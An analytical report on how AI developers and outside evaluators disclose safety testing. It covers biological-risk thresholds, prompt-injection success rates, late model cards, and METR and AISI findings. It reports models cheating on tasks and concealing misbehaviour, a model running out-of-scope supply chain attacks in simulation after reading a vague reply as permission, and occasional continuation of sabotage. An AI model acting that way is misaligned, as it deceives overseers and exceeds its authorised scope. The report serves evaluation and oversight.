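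All the chemical and biological tests used either the helpful-only version or Mythos 5, so the chapter on them has no result for Fable 5. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "significantly reduce" the risk from new types of weapon, but a reader can't tell by how much. Anthropic could have sent the red-teamers' prompts through Fable 5 and published the share that the classifiers blocked.

Anthropic reports cybersecurity results better. The cybersecurity chapter has separate sections on what the model can do and how well the safeguards withstand attack, and it includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, outside bug hunters and Anthropic's own red team. Anthropic concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

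For biology, readers can use the fallback to roughly estimate the effect of a block. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on the virology questions with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.221 for the average expert, so on this test the older model has most of the newer one's knowledge. A malicious user would probably get less from Opus 4.8 than its score suggests, because that model has its own safeguards. The scores don't show how often the classifiers miss a dangerous request, which matters more.

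The same gap appears in coverage of the newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model with two levels of protection. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. The drop could mean that the classifiers stopped flagging harmless questions or that they missed more harmful ones, and only a test with known harmful requests could distinguish the two. By then, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, so the protected product's abilities also depended on which older model Anthropic had chosen as the fallback.

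Many results fall somewhere between "before" and "after" safeguards. In October, Anthropic tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 with nearly the same standing instructions the model gets in the company's chat app, but without other protections such as real-time monitoring. The model gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

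### Checking the CB-2 decision

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are consistent because a model can be very useful to a team of experts without replacing its rarest expert.

However, the consistency depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had recently changed. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Version 3.3 of the policy narrowed this to models that could substitute for world-leading specialists. According to thezvi, Anthropic calls the change a revision in the new policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card.

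If that account is right, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed CB-2 under the older wording, since "significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing. There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because a good textbook also helps a weapons team and "significantly" is hard to define. But the June card alone doesn't give readers enough information to see that the outcome may have depended on the definition rather than the tests.

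Even under the new wording, it is hard to check how Anthropic got from its evidence to its decision. It published evidence on both sides. For CB-2, it cited the rice exercise, the virus-shell test and experts' view that this was the strongest model they had evaluated. Against CB-2, it reported that the model rarely produced approaches reviewers considered new and sometimes carried out plans in which it had already detected flaws.

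Mythos 5 passed the first published threshold on all three automated CB-2 tests, but these couldn't settle the CB-2 decision because they measure skills that Anthropic describes as "necessary but insufficient" for a dangerous model. The red-teamers' judgements about the model's ideas and planning weighed against CB-2. Anthropic published no threshold for those judgements, so readers can't tell how much better the model's ideas would have had to be to change the decision. For benchmarks, STREAM asks developers to disclose what result would have changed their decision.

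Anthropic also gave two general reasons for caution about high scores. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise and repeated attempts. The second reason is weak for the CB-2 threshold, which concerns a well-resourced team that could hire people who are good at using language models. Anthropic itself expected that better prompting and software could reduce some of the model's failures, such as made-up citations.

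Anthropic acknowledged that substitution for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". The CB-2 threshold does not specify how many areas would be enough. It requires the model to replace the expertise that is now the main barrier, so the decision depends on which skills count as the barrier. A biologist who disagreed with Anthropic about which skills those are could accept every test result in the card and still conclude that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

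Later decisions have partly depended on comparisons with the previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model as only modestly different from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Comparing a model with its predecessor is an efficient way to assess a small upgrade, but several small upgrades could add up to a large change.

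*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the November release, reports that graders in a new team exercise estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger agreed with the decision not to declare CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered that declaration.

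Readers also can't compare those 15 days with the June estimate, which averaged 72.5 days. The June teams worked on crop disease, while the November scenarios involved rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The newer model's lower figure is therefore weak evidence that it was less useful.

### How Anthropic describes the remaining risk

In the June card, Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk from known types of weapon "low but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place. For new types, it called the risk low, with significant uncertainty, but higher than for any previous model.

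Anthropic also reported that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights, which would bypass the classifiers. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising this, and it kept its existing security controls. It promised more detail in a later Risk Report, which covers all the company's models.

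How many requests the classifiers block has no bearing on the risk from stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without the classifiers. Readers might therefore want to know about Anthropic's security as well as its classifiers. Developers have good reasons to keep the details of their security private, but a summary from an outside security firm would be a reasonable substitute.

The main weakness is that Anthropic publishes no probability or scale for "low", so a reader can't tell whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Such words are also easy to get wrong. Two weeks after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had rated a different risk, harm from the model's own misaligned actions, as "low" when the chapter rated it "very low". By September it rated that risk "low" for Opus 5.5. Anthropic must mean something by the higher rating,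 but a reader can't tell how much the risk rose.

### Details that would link findings to safeguards

Anthropic's biology chapter lists strengths and weaknesses that recurred across the red-teaming exercises, but it omits several details a reader would need to follow an individual finding through to a fix. Readers could do this with the record of the invented chatbot exercise.

- **Severity.** The red-teamers scored uplift and feasibility on standard rubrics, but Anthropic mostly reports the results in phrases such as "at or near specialist-level". It doesn't publish the rubrics or how many findings received each score.
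- **Findings left open.** A dangerous ability is different from an ordinary software bug, because the developer may want to keep it for legitimate scientists and block only its misuse. The entry should therefore state which abilities a Fable 5 user can still reach. The chapter has no such list.
- **Retests.** The chapter gives no dates for repeating the red team's tasks with the safeguards on. Readers need these because Anthropic keeps changing the classifiers, and a test in June may not describe the product in November.
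- **The share each safeguard addresses.** Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and other measures together. If the classifiers stopped 95% of the red team's dangerous requests and everything else stopped 1%, a fault in the classifiers would be an emergency. If the measures overlapped heavily, it would be less serious.

Anthropic grades some findings by severity. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reports finding no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" in cybersecurity. That is useful, but the summary doesn't define "critical" or give the number of less severe jailbreaks. A developer could publish all four details as counts without describing any technique.

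### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. The user is the victim, unlike in the misuse of biology. Anthropic therefore covers prompt injection in its chapter on agent safety, outside the evaluations under its scaling policy, and no threshold like CB-2 sets a maximum acceptable success rate for these attacks.

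Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that the attack success rate in the June card's coding test was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Attackers in this test adapt to the model's behaviour and get 200 attempts per scenario. The blog doesn't specify whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, which would mean the model was much harder to attack.

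Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 87% in 200. If the newer model's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, it is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's 2.09%, but an attacker would still have about a 56% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, compared with about 99% against Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the rate per attempt is only about 0.002%, or one in 49,000.

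Success rates also can't be compared unless each is reported with its number of attempts. If one developer reported a 5% success rate from single attempts and another reported a 40% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, the second developer's rate per attempt would be about 0.26%, roughly a twentieth of the first's, assuming the attempts were independent.

Attempts are rarely independent, partly because scenarios differ, so the formula is best used as a guide to how quickly small rates can grow. The table below shows three invented sets of scenarios, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

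| How the 1% arises | Scenarios that fall within 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% rate | 87% |
| Half have a 2% rate and half can't be broken | 49% |
| One in 100 falls every time and the rest can't be broken | 1% |

When rates vary between scenarios, applying the formula to their average overestimates the chance of success. Attempts by the same attacker also tend to resemble each other, so if one fails, the next probably will too. However, a skilled attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula's estimate, because later attempts are more likely to work. In real use, a developer may notice the attempts and close the account, which limits the number of tries. The safest approach is to measure and publish success rates after 1, 10 and 200 attempts.

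For the rest of the chain, the public summaries mostly compare models and give few absolute figures. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of its predecessors. In September, it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, and the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", which is a little stronger than the card's wording because the card allows for ties.

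A company that wants an agent to read its customers' emails can learn from this that the newest model is probably a better choice than the last one, but not how often an attack would succeed with the production safeguards on, which is the risk it would be taking.

### A result from OpenAI beside Anthropic's

In the adaptive email test in OpenAI's Astra card, all 2,638 valid attempts on the "dots" agents failed. That 0% success rate looks easy to compare with the 0.41% in Anthropic's coding test.

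If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 2,638 attempts would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.11% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once.

The comparison then depends on what Anthropic's figure measures. If it is 0.41% per attempt, OpenAI's agents did better, at least on these tests. If it is 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts, Anthropic's rate per attempt is about 0.002%, well below the highest rate consistent with OpenAI's result. In that case, we can't tell from these results which system is safer.

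The tests also covered different tasks. OpenAI attacked agents that handle email, while Anthropic's figure comes from coding tasks. Each company chose its own attacking program, and a weak one can make any system look safe. OpenAI counts only "valid" attempts, so its total also depends on which attempts it excluded.

In *GPT 5.5*, a review of another OpenAI release, thezvi called that release's card "stingy" beside Anthropic's much longer ones. Extra pages of Anthropic's own tests would not make the two companies' numbers comparable, but a shared test could. Gray Swan, which supplied attacks for OpenAI's Astra card, also runs a prompt-injection benchmark on which Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate up to June. If both developers ran the same set of Gray Swan's attacks, with the same number of attempts and a list of the safeguards that were on, readers could compare the results directly.

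## Models released with a late, thin or missing report

In 2025, Google and xAI each released their most capable model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April | 22 |
| | | 17-page document, 28 April | 34 |
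| | | Card updated for the final version, 27 June | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August | 42 |

All three companies had made promises about reporting. In July 2023, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed at the White House to publish reports on major public releases that advanced the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) explain in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that these reports were supposed to include the results of adversarial testing. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in testing, if at all. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline, so a company could argue that a late report still kept its promise.

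### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro with a post, *Gemini 2.5*, in which DeepMind's chief AI technologist, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called the model an "experimental version" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The public had the model's benchmark scores 22 days before any safety results.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that specialist teams attacked the model by hand and that Google also ran automated attacks. But the results table explicitly leaves out red teaming and covers only other automated tests. Google reports those results as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On one test, the rate at which text replies broke Google's safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points. The card gives neither model's rate, so the fall could be from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. For a separate set of tests, the card describes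 violation rates as low but gives no figures. It names refusing too often and a "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might be holding the results until the model reached all its users. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had already said that the tests were complete. If so, Google chose to delay publication. The 17-page document of 28 April reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

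In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group PauseAI UK addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but also that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had received the model only after the March release. The institute could still have influenced the final version in June, so Google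 may have regarded this as testing before deployment, but the institute could not have influenced the decision to give the public the experimental version.

The lawmakers had a strong case about outside testing. Google had ample time to name the testers in its own documents, and a list of four organisations is little help to an attacker.

### GPT-4.1

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch, in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), that the company did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model and would not write a system card for it. OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, later said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model.

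This argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because if a company has tested its strongest model and found that it can't help anyone build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. But OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini and their safety report two days after GPT-4.1, so at first readers couldn't check the comparison. Kahn and Nolan also note that OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, the model whose published safety tests were the nearest available substitute.

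The argument also doesn't cover safeguards, since a less capable model can be easier to misuse. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated tests and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. That measure combines harmless digressions with real abuse, and SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a system card would have given readers OpenAI's own figures to compare. In May, OpenAI partly filled this gap by opening a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for the results of its internal tests.

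### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4* (2025). Eight days later, xAI had published no safety report and did not answer questions about one, Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

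Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of the model without a system card "reckless". According to Futurism, Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that other developers, including DeepSeek, usually publish system cards. Both work for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that the card was missing.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August and does not explain the delay. (TIME was still reporting on 29 August that no report existed, so it had probably overlooked the card.) The card doesn't use the term "red teaming", but it describes similar attacks. xAI put thousands of harmful requests to the model in six languages, with and without jailbreaks, and the model answered at most 1% of them. In a test of malicious tasks that take several steps, the model complied 14% of the time without any jailbreak.

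xAI removed the safeguards for its tests of weapons-related knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI responded with filters on biological and chemical requests. For six weeks, then, the public could use a model that scored about three times as high as experts on virology problems, with no published account of its abilities or its filters.

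The delay also makes the results harder to interpret. The card covers the versions "now available to our customers" as of August, and the main safeguard it describes is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI had changed those instructions in July, after users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The low rates in the card may therefore not apply to the product xAI launched.

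### The two late cards against the seven fields

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro, card of 16 April | Grok 4, card of 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | "Specialist teams", with no numbers | Unnamed third party for hacking; no numbers |
| Access | Nothing on the red team's access | Results for the app and the developer version; safeguards off for weapons tests |
| Methods | Manual and automated attacks, with no detail | Types of request, languages and named benchmarks |
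| Findings | None from red teaming | Success rates for each test |
| Severity | None | None for individual findings; "low risk" overall |
| Mitigations and residual risk | List of measures; no results before and after | Description of measures; almost no figures without them |
| Not tested | Nothing | Nuclear and radiological weapons, with reasons |

xAI published later than Google but filled more of the fields. Its entry on untested areas is particularly useful because few developers write one. xAI argued that governments already restrict information about nuclear weapons and closely monitor the materials. A reader may disagree with that reasoning, but at least knows that nobody ran the tests.

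### Reports since 2025

The evidence on what these companies and their rivals have published since then doesn't cover their latest models, so it is unclear whether Google's Gemini 4 Argon, xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro or Mistral's Large 4 has a safety report, or how soon after release any report appeared. The record for earlier models is mixed.

xAI's reports have become more punctual. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the date 12 August, the day on which 9to5Mac reported the model's release. Five days later, xAI issued a revised card with corrected results for four tests, including those on self-harm and honesty. Publishing on the day of release may raise the risk of errors, but a dated list of corrections is a good way to deal with them. California's law, which since January has required large developers to report at or before release, may have encouraged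 the change.

Google splits its reporting between documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes a short card, a separate report under Google's safety framework, and a supplement on methods. According to the card, the model reached none of Google's danger thresholds, but a reader has to open the framework report to learn what the thresholds are and how Google tested for them.

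Meta has improved the most. Kahn and Nolan compared its 2025 card for Llama 4 with Google's April card in length and detail. Samadi finds that Meta's 2026 report on the first Muse Spark is the most expansive single document in a set that includes cards from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta reported that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached Meta's high-risk category before safeguards, and that the risk remaining after safeguards was acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. Samadi says the second conclusion depends on how well Meta tested the safeguards.

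DeepSeek and Mistral release many models with open weights, which anybody can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had fields on safety. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral were among both the thinly and the fully documented, and a model's popularity did not predict how much its card covered.

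Those figures probably overstate how much developers disclose, because the study counted safety-related words to measure how much a card covered. A sentence warning that a model "may generate harmful content" would count, though it doesn't report a test. Late reports also do more harm when a model's weights are open. A company can add a filter to a model it runs itself when a problem is found, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

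### Preview and experimental models

Google defended the Gemini delay by saying that an experimental release lets a company collect feedback from a limited group and improve the model before the final launch, when Google would publish the card. This is partly reasonable, because a model may change several times in three months, and a detailed report on the first version would soon be out of date.

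Within days of the limited release, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, TIME reported. The lawmakers argued in their letter that a model anybody on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared the practice to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes fail.

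Google's later conduct suggests that the "experimental" label need not delay a report. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), updated in June, covers the experimental, preview and final versions. Google could have published a short first edition in March, with only the tests it had already run, and updated it later.

### Updates and variants of an older model

Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a full technical report "once per model family". Repeating every test after each small change would be expensive, and most of the results would barely change. Bankston replied that versions trained further, for example for coding, can behave very differently from the original model.

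xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) covers a programming model released in August 2025. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The rate for Grok 4 was 43%, and xAI's new risk framework required a rate below 50%.

xAI considered the release low-risk because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks and few people would use it as a general assistant. The post's reply was that losing control of a model is a risk in coding too, where the model acts on a computer. xAI's own card also concedes that people can use the model for general chat. Readers could have this argument only because xAI had tested the variant and published the result. If it had relied on the Grok 4 card, they would have assumed a rate of 43%.

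The same company's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) handles an update sensibly. It describes the model as an update to Grok 4 and Grok 3, and the testing as largely similar to Grok 4's, but still reports separate results. A developer could save effort by rerunning the less demanding automated tests on every version and citing the older report for the more demanding tests, provided it lists which tests it reran.

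### Models used only inside the company

The White House pledge covered public releases, so it didn't apply to models that only a company's own staff use. The lawmakers' definition of deployment would also exclude such models. The usual argument for the exemption is that strangers can't ask an internal model for help with a weapon, and that a public report would reveal unreleased products to competitors.

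That argument covers misuse by customers but not what the model itself might do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test, not for customers. Internal use can also last for months, and in that time staff may give a model access to the company's code and security systems.

California collects summaries of risk from internal use but keeps them confidential. Developers could disclose more without exposing current products. When they release a model, they could add a few lines to its system card giving the date staff began using it, the tests the company had completed by then, and any serious incidents between that date and the release.

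## What outside evaluators say they did not test

xAI's explanation of why it hadn't tested Grok 4 on nuclear weapons was unusual for a developer. Outside evaluators are often more open about what they left out. The best known are the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the non-profit METR. Their reports can tell a reader which version of a model they tested, which tools and safeguards were in place, how long they had, and how much to conclude from a test that found nothing. Developers then summarise the same tests in their system cards, where some of these limits disappear.

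### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

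The estimate depends on how METR counts the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skill it didn't show. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several long tasks, which is why the resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement.

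METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, so its most important safety conclusion didn't come from its own test.

The report is clear about most other aspects of scope, though it doesn't give the number of days METR had for the evaluation. METR had the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's full written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. It focused on what the model could do, not on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

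METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had passed on the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

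In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI links to the report and summarises it in one paragraph. The summary says that Sol cheated unusually often and that METR did not consider the time horizon robust. OpenAI suggests that the cheating may reflect training intended to make the model more persistent. The summary omits all three values, METR's focus on capabilities, and OpenAI's right to review the report.

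A reader who sees 11 hours beside 270 understands how much depends on the treatment of cheating, which "not robust" doesn't convey. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) made the same point four weeks before METR's report. It praised METR for showing that GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6 without the successes that exploited shortcuts. It said estimates are much more useful when readers can see which successes the evaluators disqualified and how much the result depends on that judgement. One reason to leave out numbers that the evaluator doesn't trust is that headlines would probably quote the largest.

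### AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra

In a supply chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out such attacks in a simulation, on targets outside the scope of its security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

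AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the test shows how the model behaves without them. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra had no internet access and that the test included a summary of earlier failed attempts.

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a test. AISI therefore said only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

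The instructions were also ambiguous. Astra often sent a request for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The 29.2% therefore partly reflects how Astra responds to a vague answer. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

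The zero for GPT-5.5 counts only completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so the model may have tried and failed. A small number of runs could also miss a low success rate. The coverage gives no total, but the percentages would fit 14 and 3 completed attacks in 48 runs per model. If there were 48 runs, zero successes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 6%, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

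OpenAI published its system card for Astra 25 days before AISI's report. In the card's opening summary, OpenAI calls Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". It also cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In AISI's test, Sol did better than Astra.

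Both results could be right, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anybody. The card also covers AISI's work later on, and according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, it reports there that Astra would still pursue out-of-scope actions. But someone who read only the summary would see only the favourable comparison. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limitations and noted that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

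### Limits that point in different directions

AISI's newest report, from 1 December, has a longer list of limits. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and asked models to take over the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

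Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises the caveats. Several of them make the result look more alarming than a real attack would be:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack.
- AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
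- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside.

Other limits may have led the tests to understate the models' capabilities. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human helper could all improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also called the results the models' minimum capabilities. The simulation also lacked the old, neglected systems that many real companies have, which are often easier to attack.

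A company can use this list to judge how far the result applies to its own network. The test provides little evidence about whether staff who watch for intruders around the clock would catch the model. Zero Energy was probably a harder target than a network with unpatched servers that nobody monitors.

OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that it had released the model with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but it doesn't affect AISI's conclusion, which was about what the model can do without safeguards.

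### What it means to find nothing

An evaluator that stops too early can honestly report that a real weakness is harmless. CAISI could have done so in July 2025, when it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities but at first thought that the product's other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. After more work, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time.

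Evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's Code gives 20 business days as an example. Results also depend on the budget for running the model. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a score a lower bound when performance is still rising. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show only that it couldn't solve the task under AISI's conditions.

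Some null results concern behaviour, not ability. AISI checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would secretly do poor work when asked to help with AI safety research and confirmed no cases. OpenAI's card reports this along with AISI's reasons for caution. AISI covered a limited set of scenarios, and Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of cases. When AISI placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. This summary is much more useful than the one of METR's test because it includes both the numbers and the reasons not to rely on them too heavily.

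### Advice on what to report

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has published advice on all this in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry department. It asks evaluators to disclose, at a minimum:

- the purpose of the test and the uses of the model to which it applies
- the method
- the version of the model and its settings
- the caveats, including statistical uncertainty
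- any conflicts of interest

The advice illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Evaluators should withhold test data that could help someone build a weapon, details of working attacks, and enough of their test questions to stop developers from training models on them. How much they withhold should depend on the audience, as in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, and the developer may need full details of any vulnerability. The advice suggests replacing sensitive data with a description of how the evaluators created and checked it.

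In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to decide which kind of claim they want to support, because each kind needs a different "harness", meaning the software, tools and instructions that surround a model during a test.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task when testers bring out its best | The strongest realistic harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | The set-up, the elicitation, the cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
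| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | The shared set-up, the cost, and known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness, and the effort allowed |

OpenAI also wants reports to explain how evaluators checked for problems that distort scores. These include cheating, refusals, test questions the model saw in training, faulty tasks, and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

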